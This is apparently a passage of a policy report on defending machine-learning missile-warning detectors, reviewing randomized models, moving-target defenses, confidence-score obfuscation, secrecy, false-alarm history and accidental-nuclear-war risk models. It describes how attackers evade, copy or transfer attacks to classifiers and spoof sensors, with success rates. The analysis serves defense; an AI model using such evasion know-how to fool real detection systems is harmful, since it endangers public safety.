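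Drawing for every missile almost rules out missing the whole raid, but the system would still miss three of the ten missiles on average, so commanders would see a smaller attack than the real one. The calculation also assumes that the trick works against only some of the models. If the trick exploits a blind spot that all the models share, the system will miss all ten missiles however often it draws.

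The spoofer's 97 percent also needs qualification. Lucas and colleagues assume that each attempt takes little effort and carries little risk, which is true of sending images to a website. Faking a missile launch takes much more work, and each attempt leaves data for engineers to study. Fooling the infrared software alone would normally lead to a conference, not a high-confidence warning. If the spoofer wanted to fake a ten-missile raid all at once, a new random draw for each fake missile would make that as hard as hiding ten real ones.

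A system could also draw a new model each time a satellite looks at the same missile, and report the missile if any of the drawn models detects it. This would make a missile even harder to hide, but it would cause more false alarms, because any one of the models could mistake a harmless event for a missile.

### Randomizing to prevent copying

A random draw might also make the detector harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a classification rule from examples, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn it too.

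An attacker can't perfectly copy a defender that chooses randomly between two models. The best an attacker can do is copy the model that the defender uses more often. If the models disagree on a share Δ of events and the defender picks the first with probability *q*, the copy is wrong on a share Δ × min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of decisions. A 50/50 choice maximizes this error rate.

Suppose two models have error rates of 1 and 3 percent and disagree on 4 percent of events. Choosing between them with equal probability makes the attacker's copy wrong on 2 percent of decisions, but raises the defender's own error rate from 1 to 2 percent. Mixing is worthwhile if the defender cares equally about the attacker's errors and its own. If its own accuracy matters three times as much, it should use only the better model. As in Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem, the best choice is either an even mixture or no mixture.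 When Vorobeychik and Li added attacks to the analysis, an even mixture was best against targeted attacks, and the better model alone was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

Random choice between models was tested on Enron email, using two spam filters that were each trained on half of the available features. Randomizing between the filters made them harder to copy, but the advantage faded with more training data because both filters became more accurate and therefore more alike. Two accurate models can't disagree very often, so a defender can't have both high accuracy and a detector that is very hard to copy.

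An earlier spam experiment in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) was more encouraging. Under attack, a single filter classified 66.1 percent of messages correctly, while randomly alternating between two filters with different features raised this to 86.8 percent. The attacks came from a fairly simple mathematical model, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the filters would do against an attacker who adapted more cleverly.

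A foreign military can't watch a US warning system sort events, so copying it in this way would be very difficult even without randomization. Vorobeychik and Li cite earlier work that found reverse engineering to be computationally intractable in general for an attacker who can't query the classifier. Espionage is the more serious threat. A spy who stole all the models and the odds of each being chosen would still not know which one the system would draw during an attack, provided nobody could predict or tamper with the random number generator. Randomizing therefore helps against espionage, but only to the extent that the stolen models differ.

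### Random scores against repeated queries

Recent work on randomization has looked at attackers who can query a model and see its confidence scores. Such an attacker makes a small change to the input and keeps it if the model's confidence in the right answer drops. Randomness in the scores makes this feedback less reliable.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the model's raw scores by a new random number for each query. The order of the answers, and therefore the model's decision, stays the same, but the stated confidence changes from query to query. If a detector is 80 percent sure of an attack, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying the raw scores by 2 squares the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, and multiplying them by 0.5 takes the square root of the odds, giving 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

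One strong attack, using up to 10,000 queries per image, fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image it tried. Random scaling reduced the attack's success rate to 60 percent with a narrow range of multipliers and 43 percent with a wide one. Attackers can partly offset this defense by repeating each query and averaging the answers. In a separate test that limited the number of steps, averaging ten queries per step raised the success rate from 40 to 55 percent for the narrow range and from 36 to 43 percent for the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries could cancel out the randomness, and that their defense does little against attacks that use only the network's final decision.

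A fixed distortion may work better than a random one. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) calculate scores that steer the attacker in the wrong direction. Repeating a query returns the same score, so the attacker gains nothing by averaging. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, the same kind of attack succeeded 31 percent of the time against their defense and 47 percent against random scaling. They also tried two adaptive attacks on a larger image model. The stronger one succeeded 30 percent of the time against their defense and 36 percent against random scaling.

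But fixed distortions can have patterns that an attacker learns to exploit. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, studied an older distortion that makes the scores rise in some places where they should fall. They had the attack reverse direction whenever it got stuck, and the protected model's accuracy dropped from 61.7 to 41.5 percent. Their replacement is also fixed, but its pattern is more broken up, so an attacker has more trouble telling which direction is right.

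All three defenses leave the model's decision boundary unchanged, so any blind spot remains. They only slow an attacker who searches for blind spots by querying the model, so they add little against a foreign military. If it stole the model, it could remove the distortion from the confidence scores. The distortion would also mislead operators who rely on those scores. In the alerts that the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for, showing the same event with 67 percent confidence on one screen and 94 percent on another would do more harm than good.

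## Replacing models over time and keeping the configuration secret

Choosing at random from a fixed pool of models makes each decision hard to predict, but a spy who stole the pool would still know everything the system might do. A **moving-target defense** regularly replaces or switches the deployed models, so stolen knowledge goes out of date.

Most such schemes build a pool of models, usually by altering copies of one base model and retraining them. A scheduling rule determines which model, or which combination, classifies each input. At set intervals, measured in time or number of inputs, the system retires the pool and switches to another that it has already trained.

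### Early schemes for image recognition

A carmaker may install the same image classifier in every car and leave it unchanged until the next software update. Anyone who extracts the model from one car can prepare an attack on all of them. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) proposed that each car make its own models.

fMTD makes new models, called forks, by adding random noise to the factory model's parameters and retraining. It makes 20 forks by default. For road signs, this took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer, and a car could repeat it whenever the computer was idle, such as while charging overnight. The forks vote on each image. If they disagree too much, the system flags a possible attack and can ask a person to classify the image.

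Attacks designed against the factory model always fooled it, but they fooled a single newly trained model only 7 to 17 percent of the time. With 20 forks and the best settings, the vote gave the right answer for 98 percent of the altered road signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. But when any disagreement counted as a sign of attack, the forks also flagged more than 20 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. On road signs, a setting that stopped nearly all attacks flagged 4 percent of ordinary signs. At 6,500 warning events a month, that rate would mean 260 extra checks.

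Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker had stolen the factory model and its training data, and they call the forks only "quasi-secret". An attacker who also knows the method can make similar forks and design an attack against those. The researchers didn't test such an attack.

Morphence (2021) replaces its models after a fixed number of inputs instead of waiting for idle time. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) tested an improved version with five pools of ten models, and each pool expired after 1,000 inputs. The system retrains each model on differently shifted or rotated images and trains some models on adversarial examples as well. A separate detector sends unusual-looking inputs to the adversarially trained models and ordinary inputs to the rest. The system uses the output of the most confident model in the chosen group.

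A new pool has to be ready before the last one expires. If *K* pools are waiting, each serves *Q* inputs, inputs take *t* seconds each and a new pool takes *T* seconds to build, the scheme needs

*K* × *Q* × *t* > *T*

Missile warning would meet this condition easily. At 6,500 events a month, one arrives about every seven minutes, so a pool that expired after 1,000 events would last four or five days.

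Under one strong attack on CIFAR-10, an undefended model classified 10 percent of the images correctly and a single adversarially trained model 14 percent. Morphence-2.0 reached 28 or 52 percent, depending on how readily its detector flagged inputs as suspicious. The setting that flagged more inputs lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 83.6 to 79.4 percent. The attacker had designed these images against the base model, though, so the test measures how well the pool resists attacks on the model it was derived from. Both schemes also used small networks that are now several years old.

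### An outside test on malware

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, gave moving-target defenses a harder test, using software that classifies programs as malicious or harmless. They attacked four schemes on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. The schemes were Morphence, DeepMTD (a later version of fMTD), MTDeep and StratDef. The last two use game theory to choose a model for each input. Rashid and Such designed StratDef themselves, so the test was independent for only the other three.

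One kind of attacker could submit programs and see the verdicts but knew little else. A second kind also had the training data and knew which features the detector used, but didn't have the models. Neither knew that the detector was a moving-target defense.

To test transfer attacks, the researchers trained four substitute detectors of different types. They altered a malicious program until it fooled at least three of the four before trying it on the real target. An attacker who has the training data can do this without querying the target, which makes it the closest match to a foreign military with good spies. The attack succeeded against the moving-target schemes at least 55 percent of the time on one Android dataset and mostly over 80 percent on the other.

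These rates count only programs that had fooled the attacker's own substitute models. That seems like the right measure for missile warning too, since a state would presumably discard any design that failed its own tests.

The Windows programs were harder to disguise because the attacker could add features but not remove them. The same attack never fooled StratDef on them and rarely fooled Morphence, although it beat the weaker defenses more than 95 percent of the time. A missile designer also has few changes to choose from, so the Windows result may be the better guide to missile warning.

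Attackers who could query the target did much better, even on Windows. Those who also had the training data evaded the defenses in 91 percent of Windows cases on average, counting some ordinary ensembles and a single hardened model tested for comparison. Without that data, an attacker could still evade most defenses with fewer than 150 queries.

Two of the schemes failed largely because they hardly changed. DeepMTD builds new models only when the system is idle, and its answers stayed nearly the same during the tests. MTDeep calculates the best probabilities for choosing among its models, and in these tests it always assigned all the probability to one model. Once a disguised program had fooled DeepMTD, MTDeep or Morphence, it did so again in all 100 repeat attempts. For StratDef, the average success rate of repeat attempts ranged from 53 to 95 percent in the transfer attacks.

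Rashid and Such also worked out Morphence's replacement schedule. They submitted one program thousands of times, noted when the verdict changed, and found that a pool of models lasted no more than about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish the attack before the pool is replaced. Rashid and Such recommend basing the schedule on time or chance rather than on what users do.

Their advice applies strongly to missile warning. A warning system runs around the clock and may never be idle enough for DeepMTD's rule. If it counted events to decide when to switch models, a spoofer could trigger the next switch early by creating harmless events.

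StratDef and Morphence resisted attacks better than the other two defenses, and they also had more varied models and changed their behavior more. But a plain OR rule, whose models never changed, was among the hardest defenses to evade. The tradeoff was one of the highest false alarm rates.

### What a new model inherits

Replacement works only if an attack on the old models fails on the new ones. Amich and colleagues tested this by developing attacks against Morphence-2.0's first pool of models and trying the successful ones on the next four pools. About 87 percent of the successful attacks stopped working on handwritten digits, but only about 21 percent did on CIFAR-10, where most still fooled models the attacker had never queried.

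The new pools came from the same base model and the same photographs, so they shared many of its blind spots, as similar models in an ensemble do. Training on differently transformed images helped only a little. For one kind of attack on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average transfer rate between models from 95 to 86 percent.

Training new models from scratch makes a bigger difference than forking existing ones. In the fMTD experiments, models trained from new random starting points stopped almost every attack designed against the factory model, though they took up to four times as much training as forks. Computing time is a minor expense for a national warning system, so the savings from forking would not justify the weaker protection. However, a model trained from scratch on the same launches and simulations would still learn the errors in that data.

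How much a theft is worth after a replacement therefore depends on what the thief took:

| What the adversary knows | Does retraining outdate it? | What would outdate it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and threshold | Largely, if training starts from scratch | A new model and threshold |
| Type of model and features used | No, if the design stays the same | A different type of model or different inputs |
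| Training data and simulator | No | Many new launches or a better simulator |
| How plumes and radar echoes behave | No | Different sensors, and then only in part |

Replacing a model does not help when an attack looks so much like harmless data that the defender can no longer separate the two with the existing features. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) call this "data nullification" in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. The defender then needs new features and new training data to recover.

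They illustrate the danger with two yes-or-no features. In missile warning, these could be whether an event's speed looks harmless and whether its brightness does. If a filter dismisses an event when either looks harmless, an attacker can fool it by disguising just one, and engineers can respond with a model that relies on the other. A filter that dismisses an event only when both look harmless is harder to fool, but an attacker who succeeds has disguised both, so the engineers have no undisguised feature to retrain on.

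Sethi and colleagues conclude that defenders should hide how much each feature matters, so that an attacker doesn't learn to imitate all of them. This makes sense for spam filters, which can let some spam through and recover. A warning system can't miss a nuclear attack and improve afterward, so it should use all its good features from the start. The advice fits spoofing better, because a system can survive a few fakes and improve.

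### Changing the physical system too

In an electricity grid, operators can change the physical system as well as the models. They estimate the state of the grid from meter readings, and a standard check tests whether the readings fit the power flow equations. An attacker who knows the properties of the lines can falsify several readings consistently and pass the check. A neural network can catch many of these false readings, but an adversarial example can fool it too.

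Suppose two power lines connect the same two points. The flow in each line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between the points divided by the line's reactance, which is its opposition to changes in current. With reactances of 1 and 2, an attacker who wants to fake an extra difference of 2 adds 2 to the first reading and 1 to the second. But if the operator has changed the second reactance to 4, the second reading should rise by only 0.5. The two readings then imply different angle differences, so the check detects the fake.

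Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, combined small changes of this kind with a changing pool of neural networks. On a simulated grid with 14 connection points, they found:

| Defense | Attacks detected | Time to build the models | Added operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, six with adversarial training | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
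| Large change in reactance | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| Small change in reactance, plus ten models, one with adversarial training | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

The small reactance change by itself caught only 9 percent of the attacks. With both defenses, the changed reactance made the attacker's false readings inconsistent, and the new models' blind spots no longer quite matched the ones the attacker had planned for. The operator would change the reactances every few hours and build the next pool of models in advance.

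The attacker in these tests knew the old line settings and the old base model, but not the new ones. The results therefore measure how quickly old knowledge loses its value. They don't show what happens if an attacker learns the new settings too. Chen and colleagues also used only simulated data.

Missile warning has no exact equivalent of an adjustable power line, but the nearest is probably a radar's signal. If a radar varied its frequency or pulse pattern unpredictably, a transmitter faking an echo would have to match the pattern in use at that moment, so spoofing would be harder for much the same reason as in the grid. The variation would do less to prevent hiding, because a warhead shaped to reflect little energy would probably do so over much of the radar's frequency range.

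Infrared satellites only receive signals, so there is less to vary. Operators can change where a sensor stares, and designers could let it switch between wavelengths, but neither makes a dimmed plume brighter. The satellites planned for medium orbit will see each launch site from a constantly changing angle and distance, but an adversary can predict those changes by calculating the orbits.

A physical change also makes some training data obsolete. Grid operators can calculate what readings to expect after any change, and Chen and colleagues adapted a single detector to new line settings in 19 seconds. But engineers who switched a satellite to a new wavelength couldn't record other countries' past missile tests again, so they would have to rely on simulations until they had observed enough new launches. Errors in those simulations could create new blind spots.

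### What secrecy is worth

Keeping the configuration secret is itself a defense. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures the value of one narrow part of that secrecy, hiding whether a model has any defense against adversarial examples. It tests nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. Each attack starts from a substitute model, either defended or undefended, and needs no queries to the target.

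The attacks worked best when the substitute matched the target. These are the average increases in the target's error rate, in percentage points, using a defended substitute of middling strength:

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target, CIFAR-10 | Defended target, CIFAR-10 | Undefended target, ImageNet | Defended target, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
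| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |

ImageNet is a larger and more varied collection of photographs. On both collections, defended models were much harder to attack, but attackers who guessed that the target was defended did two to four times as much damage as those who did not. Earlier tests had mostly used undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they were.

Fenaux and colleagues then used game theory to calculate how much a defender loses by announcing its choice. In one ImageNet example, the error rate under attack was 36.41 percent when the defender openly used a defended model, and 36.07 percent when it kept the choice secret and used an undefended model about 22 percent of the time. Announcing the choice made the defender worse off by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection. When the attacker could also pick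 the best of the nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

The benefit is tiny because a hardened model is usually the better choice, and an adversary would surely assume that the United States had tried to harden its warning models. To keep the adversary guessing, the United States would sometimes have to use an unhardened model, which would be reckless for a gain of a fraction of a percentage point.

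Keeping the training data and the model's verdicts secret probably protects a warning system more than keeping its configuration secret. A substitute model is most useful to an attacker if it resembles the target, so the attacker usually wants to train it on the same data. A foreign military can't download US satellite records of missile launches the way image researchers can download their training data. The target's verdicts can be even more useful than its training data. In the malware tests, substitutes trained on a modest number of the target's verdicts sometimes produced better attacks than substitutes trained on its full training data. If a warning system doesn't reveal its verdicts either, an adversary has neither source to train on.

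The classic objection to relying on secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stolen key is easy to replace, and the new key makes the old one useless. The random numbers that fMTD uses to make its forks are meant to work like a key, but the CIFAR-10 results for Morphence suggest that changing them is a poor substitute for changing a key, because a new pool of models may still have most of the old pool's blind spots.

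One theft could also end the secrecy all at once, perhaps without the defender noticing. The United States might then keep relying on a model that an adversary had plenty of time to study. Replacing models on a regular schedule limits this risk even if no one detects the theft.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders were able to set up DeepMTD and MTDeep and attack them, which is how they discovered that the schemes barely moved. If a classified system had the same flaw, only people with access could find it, and the system's builders may be the least likely to look. The government can reduce this problem by giving a separate team full access and telling it to break the system, while keeping the parameters, thresholds and training data from the public.

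### An attacker who can rarely probe

Most moving-target schemes aim to stop an attacker who learns by repeatedly testing inputs. A foreign military can hardly do that without seeing the detector's verdicts, so replacing the models every few days would mostly protect against thousands of queries it can't make. The United States also runs only one warning system, so it would gain nothing from the variety of models that fMTD would create among cars.

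However, foreign test launches and failed fakes give US engineers new data. Retraining models in response to such events is likely to help more than replacing them on a fast, fixed schedule.

Espionage is the main remaining reason to replace models regularly. An adversary may need years to redesign a missile around a stolen model, and by then a different model may be in service. The redesign would still have about a 79 percent chance of working if the CIFAR-10 result carried over, but only 13 percent if the digit result did. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true one for missile warning. But even a 21 percent chance of failure should deter a hidden attack, if the adversary knows that the models change.

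More replacements don't necessarily lower the adversary's chances further, because only the model in service on the day of the attack matters. If all the models share a blind spot, even ten replacements won't remove it. A few replacements that use different types of model and new data should therefore help more than many new versions of the same model.

Each replacement can also create a blind spot that the old model didn't have, and the military would have to recertify the system each time. It makes sense to replace models at the same time as major software updates, and sooner after a suspected leak. Engineers could keep the old model running alongside the new one for a while and hide a track from operators only if both reject it, as with an ensemble.

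## False alarms, testing and complexity across the whole warning system

Every new model brings new errors, and operators have to deal with them on ordinary days when nobody is attacking. The best public record of how often the US system raises false alarms is more than 40 years old. NORAD gave Marsh these yearly counts of emergency conferences:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
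|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Routine conferences dealt with events such as harmless launches and changes to the sensors. None of these events led to a missile attack conference, and there is no public record of the United States ever holding one.

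Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold, but Marsh gives reasons to think the system wasn't getting worse. NORAD was introducing more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. The absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980 is also hard to interpret, because NORAD had become more willing to stop the process if a sensor site didn't confirm what NORAD's screens showed.

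Marsh wrote that in all six threat assessment cases the sensor site had no indication of a launch. That doesn't fit Hart and Goldwater's account of two of them. A radar site generated the false report of October 1979, and the launches of March 1980 were real.

The display conferences mostly reflect what the sensors picked up, so they are a poor guide to faults in computers and communication lines. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of such faults before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen thought these faults might produce false information two or three times a year.

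According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD chose to stop releasing these figures in the mid-1980s. Hayes found no current equivalent in 2026. The Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month counts tracks before anyone calls a conference, so it can't be used to extend the table.

Hayes also cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that runs the infrared satellites. With two shifts a day, that would be hundreds of real launches a month, whereas the Space Force's ratio of false to real events implies about five. The two figures probably measure different things. If the higher one is closer to the truth, engineers have much more real data for training and testing than the lower one implies.

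### Three models of accidental nuclear war

Marsh used the conference counts to estimate how long it might take for a false alarm to cause a nuclear war. The thesis compares two policies. Under "launch on warning", the president might launch missiles after a report from one type of sensor. Under "launch under attack", both infrared and radar must first confirm the attack.

Marsh counted only threat assessment conferences as false alarms and put their rate at one a year. At that rate, the expected time to an accidental war under launch on warning is at least one year. It would be longer in practice, because the alarm would have to last long enough to convince a president to launch on only a low-confidence assessment.

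Under launch under attack, two false alarms have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time Marsh allowed for carrying out a launch order. For an intercontinental missile with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of one a year, the chance of this is

1 − *e*^(−27/525,600) ≈ 0.000051

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. One such overlap would occur about every 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the window is nine minutes and the wait is 58,400 years.

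Some of Marsh's simplifications exaggerate the danger. The calculation counts two alarms as confirmation even if they come from the same type of sensor and indicate different launch sites or impact areas. But it also assumes that the alarms are independent and the computers reliable, and these assumptions, which understate the danger, matter much more. If computers produced 2.5 false reports a year, in line with the NORAD spokesmen's estimate, and one in 100 looked like a confirmed attack, that alone would produce a false confirmation every 40 years on average.

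The definition of a false alarm matters just as much, because the rate of overlaps rises with the square of the alarm rate. Counting all 255 display conferences on possible threats in 1983 as 30-minute alarms gives about three overlapping pairs a year, which is far too high because most such alarms ended much sooner. Marsh criticized an earlier model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey for treating display conferences as false alarms.

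*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modeled the sequence from first alarm to launch during a crisis. It concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. Under that policy, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

A calculation shows how the figure can be so high. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 display conferences on possible threats. If one in 30 conferences lasted longer than the time available for a decision, the chance of at least one such conference during the crisis would be about 50 percent. But Wallace and colleagues' figure applies only once a crisis has begun, and a leader facing an unresolved alarm could still decide not to launch.

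Barrett and colleagues added both of these missing probabilities. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch. Rates add up across different causes, and each cause's rate is multiplied by the probabilities of the further failures it needs:

*x* = Σ *x*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ₁ × *p*ᵢ₂ × …

Here *xᵢ* is the yearly rate of one type of false alarm, and the *p* terms are the probabilities of events such as leaders deciding to launch. The chance of at least one accidental launch in a year is 1 − *e*^(−*x*). Because most inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

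| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises account for about half of the risk in the first row, although under the model's assumptions they take up less than 0.2 percent of the time. One reason is that the model drops the requirement for second-sensor confirmation in a crisis, so a display conference that staff can't resolve in time counts as a serious alarm, and display conferences are far more common than threat assessment conferences.

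The other half of the risk comes from calm periods, and a rough calculation shows how little evidence supports the estimate. There were an average of 0.86 threat assessment conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has similar alarms at the same rate, so the two countries together would have had about 63 from 1975 to 2012. For something that has never happened in *n* cases, the model's formula gives an average probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), so about one in 65 of these alarms would reach the president as an apparent attack. The same formula gives a one in three chance of a launch at that point, because the only case on record, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, did not lead to one. Multiplying the two countries' combined annual alarm rate by these two probabilities gives a risk of about 0.9 percent a year.

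If the alarm rate had been half as high throughout, this calculation would give a risk only 3 percent lower, because fewer past alarms would also mean less evidence that the system stops them. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in their full model. The calm-period estimate therefore depends mostly on the number of years without a launch, and hardly at all on the number of false alarms. However, a new defense that halved false alarms from now on should roughly halve this part of the risk, because the evidence from past alarms would remain.

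Barrett and colleagues advise readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single number. They note that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war are statistically compatible with a risk of up to 8 percent a year. The Russian half of the model is even harder to check. Podvig (2025) says there is virtually no documentary evidence on nuclear accidents, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

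The trends are more useful. If the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year, because staff would have more time to resolve false alarms. Few changes to detection software are likely to reduce the risk as much.

None of these three models includes an adversary who studies the detector. They treat ordinary false alarms as random accidents, but a spoofer could wait for a crisis, when fooling one sensor may be enough. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, covers 14 ways a nuclear war could start, including several types of false alarm.

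### When the same harmless event keeps coming back

Constant average rates also describe software errors poorly, because software that misclassifies one kind of event will do so every time. Suppose one of a system's ten models classifies a certain harmless event, such as sunlight glinting off a particular lake, as an attack, and the event recurs 50 times.

If engineers pick one model at random and keep it, there is a 10 percent chance that they pick the flawed one and all 50 events cause false alarms, and a 90 percent chance that none do. If the system instead picks a model at random for each event, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent. The expected number of false alarms is five in both cases.

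| How the system uses the ten models | Chance of any false alarm | Expected number | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, picked once | 10% | 5 | None or all 50 |
| Fresh random draw each time | 99.5% | 5 | Scattered, about one event in ten |
| Each model in turn for five events | 100% | 5 | Five in a row |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0 | None |
| Report if any model does | 100% | 50 | Every event |

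Lucas and colleagues used the same formula for an attacker who keeps resubmitting one input. A recurring harmless event has the same effect without an attacker.

The averages are equal when nobody corrects the fault. If engineers can find and correct it after three false alarms, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.3 with one fixed model but only to about 2.8 with fresh draws, because the random system will very likely produce all three. Engineers might also need more than three alarms to spot the cause in the random system, because three scattered among 47 correct answers look more like noise than three in a row do.

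This is an inference from the arithmetic, since no public study has measured how quickly engineers find such faults in a warning system. It also applies only to errors that people notice, such as false alarms. A model that would miss a real attack may show no sign of the problem until the attack comes, so testing has to find those errors beforehand.

### Testing and certifying many models

According to Hayes, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction includes two kinds of review boards. One reviews operations, and the other reviews configurations, meaning the system's equipment and software and how they fit together. A Strategic Command office also certifies satellite data for use in ITW/AA and theater warning. Engineers would presumably need approval under these procedures to put a new detection model into service.

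Testing is manageable for one new model every few years but a heavy burden for a large and changing pool. Suppose each model has to detect 3,000 simulated attacks without a miss. Passing would show with about 95 percent confidence that a model's miss rate is below 0.1 percent, provided the simulated attacks resemble real ones. Ten models would need 30,000 tests. If the radar software also comes in ten versions, there are 100 possible pairs, and testing every pair would take 300,000 tests.

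Testing each model in a randomized system separately is safer than running the 3,000 tests once on the whole system. In a single run, each model would face only about 300 tests, and a model that misses 1 percent of attacks has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests without a miss. An average or a majority vote always gives the same answer for the same input, so engineers can test the combined system directly, though they would still want to test each member to find shared weaknesses.

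Computers can easily run 300,000 simulations, but people have to examine the failures, decide which ones matter and retest the system after each correction. Replacing the models every few months would repeat much of this work, which is a strong argument for keeping the pool small and replacing models infrequently.

Random models are also harder to test against attacks. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also provide a fixed version for testing. With a fixed version, engineers can divide a small region of inputs into a grid and check every point. Lucas and colleagues searched up to six dimensions at a time. A full grid with nine values in each of six dimensions has about 530,000 points.

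Researchers tried a grid search on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense for image classifiers that makes the gradient misleading. The grid search found 95 percent of the vulnerable images that any of their methods found, while one run of a standard gradient attack found 63 percent. On an undefended model, the same gradient attack found 92 percent. A grid search could therefore expose a defense that only looks strong. A missile-track filter with dozens of features has too many combinations for a complete grid, but engineers could vary a few features at a time, such as speed and altitude.

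### Replaying an incident

NORAD found the faulty chip of June 1980 by running its computers in the same configuration until the error came back. It never managed to reproduce the exact failure of November 1979. A system that draws at random from ten models would make such searches harder. If one model caused a false alarm and nobody knew which, each replay would have a 10 percent chance of repeating it, and engineers would need 29 replays for a 95 percent chance.

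Logging each random draw solves most of this problem. The log would have to record the model, its version, the threshold, any random noise and the sensor data as the model received it. Engineers would also have to keep retired models working, since an investigation might begin after a model has been replaced.

The warning system already keeps some records of this kind. Hayes describes communications software that tracks and logs messages, and after June 1980 NORAD added programs to trace each outgoing message through its preparation. A log of random draws needs more protection than an ordinary message log, because a spy might be able to predict future draws if the log included the random number generator's starting value.

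A fixed model also makes emergency repairs simpler. The 2011 instruction allows theater warning staff to stop sending reports if a system fault keeps producing false ones. Staff using a pool of models could use a log to identify the faulty model and withdraw only that one. Without a log, they might have to shut down the whole pool or keep sending reports they no longer trust.

### Disagreements with minutes to spare

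Nobody has time to replay anything during an alert. Marsh estimated that a missile display conference would take about two minutes if the information didn't conflict and the participants readily agreed. A threat assessment conference would take about one more minute if a second sensor had already confirmed the threat. For a missile fired from a nearby submarine, each conference might have to finish in 30 seconds.

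If several models disagreed, the condition that makes those times possible would no longer hold. The sensors already cause confusion. Marsh noted that four or five missiles could look like 30, especially with debris present. If a satellite and a radar placed the same launch in different locations, the system could display two launches.

An ensemble could increase the number of duplicate reports. The instruction's list of reporting errors includes the "double release", in which one unit reports a single missile under two track numbers. The unit then has to cancel one report and confirm the other in a voice conference. If three models each created a track from the same satellite data, software would have to merge the tracks before any report went out.

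Hart and Goldwater asked in 1980 whether checklists could cover every scenario and whether officers had enough training to know when to rely on their own judgment. More models would make both problems worse. If two models classify a track as harmless and a third classifies it as a missile, the officer needs to know how often each is wrong on that kind of event, and those error rates would change every time a model was replaced.

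Operators would have less to interpret if designers set the models' voting rule in advance and showed them one result. The software would save each model's verdict for engineers to study later. The display should still show the infrared and radar verdicts separately.

### When a backup adds a way to fail

More models can also make the whole system less reliable. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of attacks, their misses are independent, and the system reports an attack if any model does. Suppose also that each model adds a 0.1 percent chance of a fault that stops the software they all share. The system's total chance of failure is then about 10.1 percent with one model, 1.2 percent with two, 0.4 percent with three, 0.41 percent with four and 0.5 percent with five, so the fourth and fifth models make it less reliable. If the models share blind spots, as real ones do, the extra models help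 even less.

Writing about nuclear safety in general, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a 2004 article on redundancy that backups can backfire. A fault may spread from a backup to the parts it was meant to protect. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch an error. An organization that feels safer may also take greater risks, for example by running a system faster or closer to its limits.

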